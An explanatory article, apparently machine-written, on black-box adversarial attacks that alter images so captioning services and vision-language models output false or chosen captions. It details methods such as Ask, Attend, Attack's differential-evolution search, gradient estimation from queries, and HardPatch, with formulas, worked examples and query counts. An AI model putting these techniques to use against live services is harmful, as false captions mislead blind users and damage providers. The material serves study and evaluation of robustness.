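# Black-box adversarial attacks on image captioning services and the risk to the provider's reputation

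## What is an image captioning service, and how can a picture be made to fool it?

An image captioning service is a deployed system that takes an image and returns a text description of it. Some services run a dedicated captioner, a model built only for this task. Others run a general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes text, and can describe a picture on request. In both cases, the company that runs the system is the provider, and the captions appear under its name.

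Researchers have known for about a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make captioning systems describe something that is not there. In an early demonstration, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) invisibly altered a photograph of a stop sign so that a captioner described a brown teddy bear on a bed. A picture altered this way, so that a model misreads it but people still see the original content, is called an adversarial image. Because the provider's product produced the caption, a false or offensive one can harm the provider's reputation, even though the provider neither altered the picture nor chose the words.

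### From pixels to a sentence

Most captioners have two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. A text decoder then writes the description from the embedding, one word at a time.

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, built the version that many of the early attacks took as their test case. Their decoder receives the embedding once, followed by a special start word. It then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, a word is chosen, and that word goes back in as input for the next step, until the decoder produces a special stop word. (In practice the program keeps the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step instead of committing to one.) Written out, the probability of a caption with words t₁ to tₙ, given the embedding v, is

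p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, gives the same formula for current systems. The decoder gets all its information about the picture from v, so anyone who can change v can change the caption, even if the picture looks the same to a person. Because each word depends on the words before it, a wrong noun early in the sentence tends to make later words wrong too.

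The basic design has stayed the same since 2014, but its parts have changed. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent models have converged on a pretrained image encoder that feeds a pretrained large language model. The encoder typically cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and produces an embedding for each. Developers often take the encoder off the shelf, and *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular. CLIP's developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that the embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption are close to each other in a shared space. The reuse of a few public encoders is one reason to worry about transfer attacks, in which an attacker crafts an image on a public model and relies on it to fool a hidden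 one.

### Where captions reach the public

Image captioning services are mainly for blind and partially sighted people. A screen reader reads aloud what is on the screen, including any alternative text ("alt text") attached to a picture. Pictures often have no alt text, and a captioning service can then supply a description. TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, has a "Describe image" command, and on Pixel 9 and later phones it can describe pictures automatically, according to Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*, which also warns that some results may be inaccurate. Users can also ask follow-up questions. Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* gives the example of asking about the make and colour of a guitar in a photo that a friend has texted.

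Word and PowerPoint show the caption first to the document's author. Microsoft attaches a notice that the description may be inaccurate and encourages users to review it. The company has been replacing its older captioning model with generative ones, on Windows in November 2025 and on the Mac in March 2026. *Generate richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint for Mac* (Salma, 2026) compares the old and new captions. For one chart, the old model returned "A bar chart of revenue", while the new one returned a full sentence about the US vertical farming market, with dollar figures and dates. The new caption is far more useful, but it also contains far more details that could be wrong.

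Social networks add a complication because the person who posts the picture and the person who hears the caption are strangers. Facebook generates hedged alt text for photos, such as "May be an image of 5 people", a form that appears in its *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021). Instagram has a similar feature and lets the poster replace the text. On X, paying subscribers can press a button on an image post to ask the assistant Grok about the picture, as TechRadar's *Grok gets glasses to see what you're talking about* reported at the launch. A blind listener usually has no way to check the caption against the photo.

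### How small is a small change?

A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Attack studies limit how much these numbers may change, and this limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

Suppose ε is 8 grey levels out of 255. A purple pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 may then end up anywhere between 112 and 128 in red, 56 and 72 in green, and 192 and 208 in blue. Hardly anyone would spot a shift of this size, which is about 3% of the full range. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker chooses separately whether to raise or lower each one. Changes that all push the embedding the same way add up, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out inside the encoder.

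Limiting the average change to 8 is a much looser rule, because the attacker can change some values a lot as long as others stay the same. In the same image, the attacker could turn a black square 39 pixels on a side pure white and leave everything else untouched. Everyone would notice the square, but the average change would still be under 8.

The studies use different kinds of budget for how much a picture may change, so a budget's size means little without knowing its kind. *I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) caps the change to any single pixel, at values from 0.05 to 0.3. If its pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, that is roughly 13 to 77 grey levels, and the upper end is hard to call imperceptible. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) caps the average change. Chen and colleagues set no cap and have the program keep the total change (the Euclidean distance between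 the original and altered images) as small as it can.

### What the attacker gets to see

How hard the job is depends mostly on what the attacker knows about the model. The most comfortable position is full access, which the literature calls white-box: the attacker has the design and weights of both encoder and decoder, and the probability of every word. With these a program can calculate, for each pixel value, which way to nudge it to make a wanted word more likely. Chen and colleagues turn this into a search for the change δ to an image I that minimises

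c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖²

The second term keeps the change to the picture small. The loss compares the score of the wanted word with that of the highest-scoring alternative at every position in the sentence, and the attack lowers the loss until the wanted word leads by a set margin. The constant c sets the balance between the loss and the second term. The program raises c tenfold at a time until the attack works, then searches for a smaller value that still works. A run of 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per image on one graphics card.

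The next level is grey-box access, where the attacker has only the encoder. The attacker cannot calculate anything about the words the decoder will produce, so Lapid and Sipper work only with embeddings. They compare these using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To get any wrong caption, they alter the image so that its embedding moves away from the original's. To get a particular caption, they choose a second picture that shows the desired content and move the embedding towards that picture's. Many encoders are free to download, so this level of access is less unusual than it sounds.

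An attacker with black-box access can submit images and see the outputs, but knows nothing about the model's weights or design. If the outputs include word probabilities, the attacker can try a change to the image and see whether the wanted word became slightly more likely. If the service returns only the finished text, most small changes produce the same sentence as before and reveal nothing. Attacks that need only the text are called decision-based, and the Ask, Attend, Attack method is one of them. Someone using TalkBack or the alt text button in Word also gets only a sentence, without probabilities.

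Researchers do not always agree on which attacks count as black-box. Zeng and colleagues classify one well-known "black-box" attack as grey-box because it used the target model's own encoder as its stand-in. I think they are right, because in their own comparison the attack became almost ineffective when they swapped in a different encoder.

### Any wrong caption, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong caption, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Chen and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, in which the caption only had to include certain keywords. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", their altered photo of a cake produced the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The difference matters to a provider because an untargeted attack will mostly yield captions that are merely silly.

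Either kind of attack is harder against a captioner than against a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are nonsense that no captioner would write, and many of the rest are different ways of describing the same scene. Chen and colleagues point out that a captioner cannot produce kinds of sentence absent from its training data, so they took their target captions from the model's captions for other images. Their success rates therefore apply to sentences the model already produces, rather than to every caption an attacker might want.

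They also tested whether older attacks on classifiers would fool a captioner. On 800 images, two standard methods fooled the captioner's encoder, used as a classifier, every time. When the same images went through the whole captioner, the success rates fell to 22.4% and 34.5%, even under a generous criterion. The caption only had to include a word from the target label or from a broader category up to five levels above it, so "food" would count for broccoli. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, explain that the decoder works from a hidden layer of the encoder rather than from the label, so an attack that changes the label may leave much of that layer unchanged.

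### When is a caption close enough?

With so many possible sentences, success becomes a matter of degree. Aafaq and colleagues wanted the caption "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground". One of their images produced a dog looking around with its mouth open, which fell below their lowest similarity threshold and went down as a failure, though the dog was there. Studies handle this with automatic scores that compare the caption with the target text:

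- The CLIP text score measures how close the two sentences lie as embeddings from CLIP's text encoder.
- BLEU measures how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the target, with a penalty for captions that are too short.
- METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and shared word stems, and gives weight to how much of the target the caption covers.
- SPICE turns both sentences into graphs of the scene they describe and compares the graphs.

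A similar name causes some confusion. CLIPScore, often shortened to "CLIP score", compares a caption with an image, not with another text.

These scores are above zero even without an attack. Zeng and colleagues compared their target texts with the captions of unaltered images, and one captioner already averaged 0.64 on the CLIP text score, 0.24 on BLEU, 0.20 on METEOR and 0.16 on SPICE. A CLIP text score of 0.65 after an attack would therefore show almost no effect. The scores also agree only modestly with human judges. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, report weak correlations for the word-matching scores, with BLEU the worst of them on several test sets. The scores can also mislead about the risk to reputation, because a caption that matches the target in every word but one can score very well even if the missing word was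 the insult.

### The first attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked the captioner of Vinyals and colleagues with full access and got the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 images. When they only required one, two or three keywords in the caption, the rate was between 96% and 97.5%. The average change was about half a grey level per colour value, if spread evenly over an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for that encoder. In 2021, Aafaq and colleagues showed that access to the encoder alone was enough, using a second neural network to generate the changes. In 2023, Lapid and Sipper used a simpler method, direct optimisation, against ViT-GPT2, then the most used image-to-text model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At a maximum change of 0.05 per pixel, their untargeted attack lowered the average match between image and caption, measured by CLIPScore, from 0.273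 to 0.166. Larger allowed changes did not reliably lower it further, but the starting scores also varied, which makes the comparison shaky. Their evidence for targeted attacks is weaker, because they write that the model often gave the exact target caption but don't give a count, and a falling CLIPScore shows only that the caption no longer fits the picture. They also submitted images to the copy of the model that Hugging Face hosts, and it returned the same false captions as their local copy. They had no information about how the company had deployed the model, but they did know which encoder it used. An attacker without that knowledge must guess the encoder or work from the captions the service returns.

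## How can an attacker steer a caption by seeing only the text that comes back?

An attacker who sees only the finished caption can still measure how close it is to the one they want. Suppose the attacker wants the caption "a dog sleeping on a sofa". They submit two altered copies of a photo, and the service describes one as "a cat sitting on a chair" and the other as "a woman holding a phone". The first caption is closer, so the attacker keeps that copy, alters it in several new ways, submits the results and again keeps the best. After enough rounds, the caption may match the one they want.

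The attacker computes the measure of closeness on their own machine, since the service doesn't supply it. They turn both sentences into embeddings with a public text encoder, usually CLIP's, and take the cosine similarity. This gives partial credit for similar meaning, which the search needs. "Puppy asleep on couch" shares only one word with the wanted caption, so BLEU would give it a very low score, but the two embeddings lie close together.

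### The search problem

Zeng and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Given an original image x, a captioner G and a wanted text y, find the altered image x′ that

maximises S(G(x′), y), subject to (1/n) × Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

S is the similarity between two texts, and n is the number of colour values in the image. The constraint therefore limits the average change per colour value, not the maximum. The images have 196,608 colour values, the number in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

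Most small changes to the image don't alter the caption, so the score usually stays the same. When the caption does change, the score jumps. The attacker therefore has to change many values at once, by enough to alter some of the caption's words.

One solution is to try random changes and average what they reveal. In 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with 100 noisy copies of the current image at each step. They compared each copy's score with that of the current image and estimated the best direction of change as

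g ≈ (1 / Nσ) × Σ [S(G(x′ + σδₖ), y) − S(G(x′), y)] × δₖ

Here δₖ is the k-th random noise pattern, σ its size and N the number of copies. A pattern that raised the score shifts the estimate towards that pattern, one that lowered the score shifts it away, and one that left the caption unchanged has no effect. The program then moves every colour value one grey level in the estimated direction and repeats the procedure for a total of eight steps.

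The attack began from images crafted on public models, so part of its success did not come from the returned text. On a system named Img2Prompt, this crafting alone made little difference: the average similarity between the response and the text the attacker wanted was 0.461 for unaltered photos and 0.476 for the crafted images. Querying the system then raised it to 0.791. On BLIP-2, another open model, the queries raised it only from 0.543 to 0.638. No colour value changed by more than 8 grey levels. Caption similarity can therefore guide a search even when changes to the image are this limited, though how well it does so depends on the model.

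Zeng and colleagues used differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of altered images and combines them, rather than estimating a direction of change. Their method has three stages, called Ask, Attend and Attack.

### Ask: finding words within reach

In the first stage, the attacker learns which words the captioner already produces for images close to the original. The attacker chooses a theme, such as "animal" or "photograph". A program makes 40 copies of the photo, adds random noise to each and submits them. It then mixes the copies to make new ones, and keeps a new copy if its caption fits the theme at least as well as the caption of the copy it would replace. In every round, the program adds the nouns, adjectives and verbs from the surviving copies' captions to a list, which Zeng and colleagues call the target semantic dictionary. The attacker writes the target sentence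 from this list. For the theme "photograph", their example is "a cute girl using a phone to take pictures of the fantastic TV".

To judge how well a caption fits the theme, the program counts matching words, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. With the settings that Zeng and colleagues used, the score is

(1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³) × 2PR / (P + R)

where m is the number of matching words, P is m divided by the length of the caption, R is m divided by the length of the theme, and c is the number of unbroken runs that the matching words form. Take the theme "photograph" and the caption "a man taking a picture of a dog". If "picture" counts as the only match, P is 1/8, R is 1, and the score is 0.5 × 0.22, or 0.11. A caption without any match scores zero.

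Most captions will not mention a one-word theme, so ties at zero should be common. Because a new copy replaces the old one even when their scores tie, the population keeps changing when no caption mentions the theme, and the list picks up whatever words those captions contain. That may be how "TV" got into a list about photography.

Vague themes worked better than detailed ones. At an average budget of 25 grey levels, the theme "animal" produced about 90 words, compared with about 80 for "a dog is running after a cat". At an average of 10, the counts were 51 and 39. The words produced for "animal" were also closer to their theme, with a mean CLIP text score of about 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the detailed theme.

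### Attend: choosing where to change the picture

Searching all 196,608 colour values equally would be slow, so the second stage selects which parts of the picture may change most. The program first finds the closest match to the target sentence among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. It then runs the original photo through a surrogate model, a public classifier called ResNet-50, and computes a heatmap for that category using a technique called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses the classifier's internal features to estimate how much each part of the picture contributes to the category's probability. The heatmap gives each pixel a number Aᵢ between 0 and 1.

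In the last stage, each colour value starts at a random point within Aᵢ × η of its original. Zeng and colleagues set η to ε divided by the heatmap's average, so that the permitted changes average exactly ε. The whole image then stays within the budget as long as every value stays within its range. Their heatmaps average roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so at ε = 25 a pixel at the hottest point can change by about 63 to 83 grey levels, while pixels in the cold areas hardly change.

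Uneven ranges leave fewer images to search than equal ranges with the same average. Two values with ranges of 40 and 10 levels allow 400 combinations, compared with 625 if both ranges are 25. Over nearly 200,000 values, the difference becomes enormous.

The attacker uses the surrogate classifier only to get the heatmap, not to craft the adversarial image, as they would in a transfer attack. The choice of classifier seems to matter little. Zeng and colleagues tried several for the target caption "a woman is holding a pair of shoes" and got similar heatmaps and final scores.

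### Attack: evolving the image

The last stage is the actual search for an image that produces the target sentence. The program again starts with 40 altered copies, now with the noise scaled by the heatmap. It submits each one and notes the distance between its caption and the target, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. In each round, or generation, it then does the following for every copy xⱼ:

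1. **Mutation.** It picks two other copies at random, xₐ and x_b, and computes v = xⱼ + 0.7 × (xₐ − x_b) + 0.7 × (x_best − xⱼ), where x_best is the copy with the lowest distance so far.
2. **Crossover.** For each colour value separately, it takes the value from v with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps the value from xⱼ. The result is a trial image.
3. **Selection.** It submits the trial image. If the new caption is at least as close to the target as the caption of xⱼ, the trial image replaces xⱼ.

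The difference between two random copies makes the search explore. The steps are large early on, when the copies differ a lot, and shrink as the copies become more alike. The pull towards the best copy spreads changes that have already worked. Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with one that builds v from random copies alone. On ViT-GPT2, the random rule needed more generations (57 on average instead of 46) and ended with a lower CLIP text score (0.87 instead of 0.95). A genetic algorithm stopped improving after 15 generations at 0.75, not far above the 0.64 of unaltered photos.

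A toy example shows one generation at work. Take a greyscale image with three pixels, whose values are 120, 64 and 200, and an average budget of 20 grey levels. The heatmap is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which averages 0.5, so η is 40 and the pixels may change by up to 32, 20 and 8 levels. The population has four copies, which we can write as changes from the original:

- copy 1: +10, −15, +5
- copy 2, the best so far: +30, −5, −5
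- copy 3: −4, +12, +3
- copy 4: +6, −8, +3

To update copy 1, the program happens to draw copies 3 and 4 for the random difference.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| 0.7 × (copy 3 − copy 4) | −7 | +14 | 0 |
| 0.7 × (copy 2 − copy 1) | +14 | +7 | −7 |
| Mutated version (sum of the above) | +17 | +6 | −2 |
| Random number for crossover | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
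| Trial image | +17 | +6 | +5 |

The random numbers for the first two pixels are below 0.7, so the trial image takes their values from the mutated version. The third number is above 0.7, so pixel 3 keeps its old change of +5. The trial image's pixel values are 137, 70 and 205, and its average change of 9.3 levels is well within the budget.

The program then submits the trial image. Suppose the target caption is "a dog sleeping on a sofa" and copy 1 produced "a cat sitting on a chair", at a distance of 0.22 from the target (the distances here are invented). If the trial image produces "a dog sitting on a chair", at 0.12, it replaces copy 1. It also becomes the new best copy if the previous best was copy 2, at 0.15. If the caption were instead "a woman holding a phone", the program would discard the trial image and keep copy 1. The program repeats these steps for copies 2, 3 and 4, which completes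 the generation after four queries.

### How well it worked

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on two open captioners, ViT-GPT2 and the older Show-Attend-Tell, using photos from Flickr30k, which has 31,783 pictures with five human captions each. They compared it with two attacks that use the image encoder, Lapid and Sipper's embedding-matching method and Zhao and colleagues' attack, which also uses queries. Each cell in the table below gives the CLIP text score, then BLEU, both measured against the target sentence.

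| | ViT-GPT2, ε = 25 | ViT-GPT2, ε = 15 | Show-Attend-Tell, ε = 25 | Show-Attend-Tell, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.65 / 0.23 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| Encoder attack with the captioner's own encoder | 0.82 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
| The same, plus queries | 0.83 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| Encoder attack plus queries, with CLIP's encoder instead | 0.65 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.65 / 0.23 | 0.66 / 0.25 |
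| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.57 |
| Without the heatmap | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.83 / 0.43 |
| Without the word list | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.34 |

The text-only method beat attacks that used the captioner's own encoder, even though those attacks had more information. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder attacks' need for a picture of the desired content. The attacker makes one from the target sentence with an image generator, but the captioner may describe it in quite different words. In one example, the target was "a man is watching tv" and the generated picture showed this, but the captioner described it as "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". Even an attack that matched the picture's embedding perfectly would have produced the caption with the fire hydrant. The text-only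 method avoids this problem because it scores the caption itself.

The CLIP text scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the search optimises that score. BLEU has faults but is the fairer comparison here, and Ask, Attend, Attack also leads on BLEU in every column. The size of the lead depends on how much the attack may change the image. At an average change of 15 grey levels on ViT-GPT2, the method beat the best encoder attack by 0.10 in BLEU and only 0.03 in the CLIP text score.

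The near-zero result in the row with CLIP's encoder is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues take it as proof that the older attacks depend on the captioner's own encoder. That explains why the crafted starting image fails, but the query part of the attack uses only the returned text, not the encoder. Zhao and colleagues had found that queries alone could make the attack work on Img2Prompt even from a useless starting image, and with a smaller budget. The difference in captioners may explain the discrepancy, or the rerun may have used fewer queries. Either way, the result is weak evidence against the older text-guided attacks.

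### The target has to be within reach

Removing the word list hurt the method more than removing the heatmap. With random words as targets, the method scored below both encoder attacks on CLIP text score, BLEU and METEOR, for both captioners and both budgets. It still scored better only on SPICE. Although random words are unusually hard targets, the result suggests that much of the method's strength comes from choosing sentences that are easy to reach.

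Zeng and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale with two word lists, one for "animal" and one for "photograph". They wrote six target sentences in different ways and looked at the resulting captions.

| Target | Source of the words | Caption after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| a bird is flying through air | "Animal" list | a bird is flying through the air |
| a girl is taking pictures by camera | "Photograph" list | a girl is using a camera to take pictures |
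| a camera is flying through the air | Both lists mixed | a man is holding a camera |
| a giraffe is eating grass | Animal theme, but no listed words | a person is cutting a piece of food |
| a boy is capturing a beautiful moment | Photography theme, but no listed words | a man is looking at his cell phone |
| the helicopter is hovering in the sky | Neither theme, no listed words | a man is holding a knife in his hand |

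Both targets from a single list worked. The mixed target produced the camera but not the flying, and the three targets from outside the lists failed completely. Six sentences are very few, and Zeng and colleagues give no success rates for the different ways of choosing words, but the pattern fits how the search works. The words on the list have already appeared in captions of slightly altered copies, so some copies will probably score well from the start, and the program can build on them. If no copy produces anything like "giraffe", the scores can't guide the search toward that word.

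The failed attacks still produced false captions, including one that described someone holding a knife. An attacker who will accept any embarrassing caption has an easier task than one who wants a particular sentence.

### The budget is generous

Zeng and colleagues limit the average change to 25, so with their heatmaps some pixels can move by about 80 levels. Zhao and colleagues describe a maximum of 8 as the most common limit in the field, so the difference between the two limits is greater than the roughly threefold ratio of 25 to 8. On their conference slides, Zeng and colleagues describe the limit as applying to each pixel, but the formula and the definition of ε in their paper both refer to the average.

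This also affects the comparison with the encoder attacks. Zeng and colleagues cite Lapid and Sipper for the average measure, but Lapid and Sipper cap the maximum. If the older encoder attacks ran with a maximum of 25 while Ask, Attend, Attack ran with an average of 25, the encoder attacks had a stricter limit, which accounts for part of the gap in the table.

For smaller budgets, Zeng and colleagues give only one worked example, with the target "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror" and average budgets of 25, 15, 10 and 5. They conclude from it that larger changes work better but are easier to notice, and that the attack fails when the change is too small. They report no average scores for budgets below 15, so the experiments don't show how often the method would work with changes that people can't see.

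### Other reasons for caution

Before the attacks, Zeng and colleagues removed every photo whose machine caption had a similarity score below 0.7 with the human caption. Lapid and Sipper had introduced this filter because the captioner sometimes described things that weren't in the picture. The filter is sensible because an attack can't be judged on a caption that was already wrong, and it doesn't obviously make the attack look better. But it limits the results to photos that the captioner handled well, and users of a real service also upload blurry and cluttered ones.

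Zeng and colleagues are less clear about how they arrived at the averages. In the appendix, they write that they repeated the experiments ten times and took the "optimal performance" for each, which suggests that the table shows the best of ten runs. In the paper's checklist, they describe the figures as means over ten repetitions. If the table does show the best runs, a typical run would be worse than the reported figures. At least one figure also looks wrong. The CLIP text score of 0.952 has a reported standard deviation of 0.29, but scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 0.2.

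The paper also reports average similarities but no attack success rate, so readers can't tell how many photos produced the target sentence and how many produced only something related to it. The researchers ran both captioners on their own computers and did not attack any commercial service, with its filters, newer models and unknown image processing.

Zeng and colleagues' claim to the first black-box attack on image-to-text models is too broad. Their preprint appeared in August 2024, six months after *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presented an untargeted black-box attack on captioners that also used differential evolution. Zhao and colleagues had used returned text to steer towards a chosen response a year before that. In their appendix, Zeng and colleagues claim only the first *targeted* black-box attack, which holds up if one excludes attacks that begin with an image crafted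 on a public encoder. Such claims are common in this field. In November 2026, *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented its search, which is guided by the same kind of caption similarity, as the first attack on large vision-language models to use only their text output.

### How many queries the search takes

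Zeng and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but we can estimate it from their other figures. Each generation requires one query for each of the 40 copies, and on ViT-GPT2 the last stage took 46.47 generations on average. That makes roughly 1,900 queries, including the 40 needed to score the starting copies. The number varied a lot between images. The standard deviation was 37 generations, so an image one standard deviation above the average would need about 3,300 queries.

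Their timing data suggest a higher number of queries. One generation with 40 copies took 1.14 seconds, so 46 generations should take about 53 seconds, but the example they timed took 151 seconds to reach a CLIP text score of 0.951. If the program spent all of that time on the last stage, it ran about 132 generations and made about 5,300 queries. The example may have been slow, or the time may include the earlier stages.

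The Ask stage adds 40 queries per generation, but Zeng and colleagues don't state how many generations they ran. The Attend stage adds none, because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine. If the published scores are the best of ten runs, matching them would take ten times as many queries, or about 19,000 for the last stage alone.

A smaller population would use fewer queries per generation but give worse results. In a test with one target sentence, populations of 10 and 20 got stuck at CLIP text scores of about 0.8 and 0.9, while populations larger than 40 reached the exact sentence. Zeng and colleagues chose 40 as a compromise. They list the high number of queries among the method's main weaknesses, since a provider could stop the attack by limiting them.

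## How many queries does an attack need, and would it work on a live service?

The number of queries depends on how much the attacker learns from each one and how specific the goal is. Published figures range from about 10 queries to change a photo's top label to several million to produce a chosen label that persists when the picture is rotated. Ask, Attend, Attack needs an estimated 1,900 queries per image. Most of the low figures come from attacks on labels, and at least one low figure for captions is inconsistent.

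### Estimating a gradient

Suppose a service returns a score along with its answer, such as its confidence that a photo shows a dog. The attacker would like to know, for every colour value in the picture, whether raising it would raise the score and by how much. This list of slopes is the gradient. With full access a program can calculate it exactly. With black-box access the attacker has to estimate it from random patterns and take small steps in the estimated direction, as in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. In an older version of this method, the attacker adds each pattern to the picture, subtracts it as well, and compares the two scores. The estimate is

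g ≈ (1/n) × Σ [(F(x + σδₖ) − F(x − σδₖ)) / 2σ] × δₖ

where F is the score, x the current image, δₖ the k-th random pattern, σ its size and n the number of pairs.

Take a picture with only two pixels and a "dog" score of 0.40. Unknown to the attacker, brightening the first pixel by one level raises the score by 0.02, and brightening the second lowers it by 0.01. The attacker tries two patterns, with σ set to 1:

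| Pattern | Score when added | Score when subtracted | Half the difference | Times the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 | (+0.01, +0.01) |
| (+1, −1) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.03 | (+0.03, −0.03) |

The average of the last column is (+0.02, −0.01), which is the true gradient. Four queries were enough because two patterns cover every direction in which a two-pixel picture can change. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so 100 pairs of queries cover only a tiny share of the directions, and the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would be about 0.02. The attack still works, but it needs many steps because each one helps only slightly.

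Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used this method on a classifier with 1,000 categories. They made it choose a randomly selected wrong category for 99.2% of 1,000 photos, with an average of 24,780 queries per photo and a maximum change of about 13 grey levels. Earlier methods had needed millions of queries. When the classifier revealed only its ten highest scores, the average rose to 104,342 queries because the target category was usually missing from the list. The attacker therefore had to start with a photo of the target object and gradually turn it into the original photo, keeping the target category in the top ten throughout.

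They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photos. One altered photo of a rifle lost its gun-related labels, and a photo of skiers was labelled "dog". These are single examples, without a success rate or a query count. Two years later, Guo, Gardner and colleagues ran a larger test in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), using a method that drops the gradient estimate. Their program adds a random pattern to the photo and keeps the change if the confidence in the original labels falls. If not, it tries subtracting the pattern. After 5,000 queries per photo, this had removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 photos on Google Cloud Vision. In one case, a picture of camera equipment got "weapon" and "gun" as its top labels. The service had already given the unaltered photo both labels with lower scores, so the attack strengthened a mistake that the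 service was already close to making.

All of these attacks on Google's service relied on its confidence scores. If a captioning service returns only text, the attacker has to use caption similarity as F. In the two-pixel example, all four altered pictures would almost certainly get the same caption, so the attacker would learn nothing from the four queries.

### Attacking a few hundred pixels

An attack can save queries by searching fewer values. AICAttack, the untargeted attack on captioners by Li and colleagues, changes only 500 or 1,000 pixels. It first runs the photo through a captioner with an attention mechanism, which gives every pixel a weight for each word of the caption. It adds up each pixel's weights over the whole sentence and selects the half of the picture with the highest totals. Differential evolution then searches this half for the pixels to change and the colours to give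 them, with a maximum change of 50 grey levels. At each step it keeps the image whose caption has the lower BLEU score against the correct caption.

The attack reduced BLEU, but not by much on BLIP, the newer of the two captioners. On photos from COCO, a large collection with five human captions per picture, the BLEU score for single words and word pairs fell by 0.188 from about 0.50 for Show-Attend-Tell, and by 0.104 from about 0.49 for BLIP. Choosing the pixels at random gave drops of 0.179 and 0.073, so the attention map made almost no difference on Show-Attend-Tell and a modest one on BLIP.

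BLEU also falls when a caption is reworded without becoming false, so neither drop shows how many captions became false. Li and colleagues don't report how many captions described something that wasn't in the picture.

They also give no query count. The attack needs only about five generations, but the number of queries in each depends on the population size, which they don't specify. A population of 50, the size they used for a rival search method, would mean about 300 queries. That would be few compared with Ask, Attend, Attack, but the goal is also much easier, since the attack only has to make the caption worse.

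### HardPatch and its 150 queries

HardPatch, the attack that Ai and colleagues presented in November 2026, concentrates its changes in a few square patches and can aim for a chosen text. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. It blacks out each patch in turn, submits the picture, and measures how far the new text moves away from the original one.
2. It fills the patch that mattered most with random noise.
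3. It tries 200 small random changes to this noise, submitting the picture each time. It averages the changes that brought the text closer to the target and moves the noise in that direction. This is one update.
4. After 100 updates, it checks whether the text is close enough to the target. If not, it goes on to the next most important patch, up to a limit of four.

"Close enough" means a CLIP text score of at least 0.8. An untargeted attack has to bring the score against the original text below 0.6. Four patches cover about 8% of the picture. Ai and colleagues give a maximum change of 16 grey levels for most experiments, though they don't explain how noise that replaces a patch can stay that close to the original pixels.

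Ai and colleagues tested the attack on four open vision-language models, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. The main target was the word "Unknown". When the models captioned COCO photos, the average similarity to this target rose from 0.44–0.51 to 0.80–0.84. Blacking out patches without adding noise barely raised it, so the attack does more than hide the main object. The final scores are averages, though, and are just above the score at which the program stops. Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match with the target text, but they don't report how often they got one.

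For a live service, the most important claim Ai and colleagues make is the number of queries, which they put at 150 in one comparison and at 100 to 300 in another. Their settings imply far more. The first step takes 49 queries and each update takes 200, so the attack has used 249 by the end of its first update. Four patches with 100 updates each would take about 80,000.

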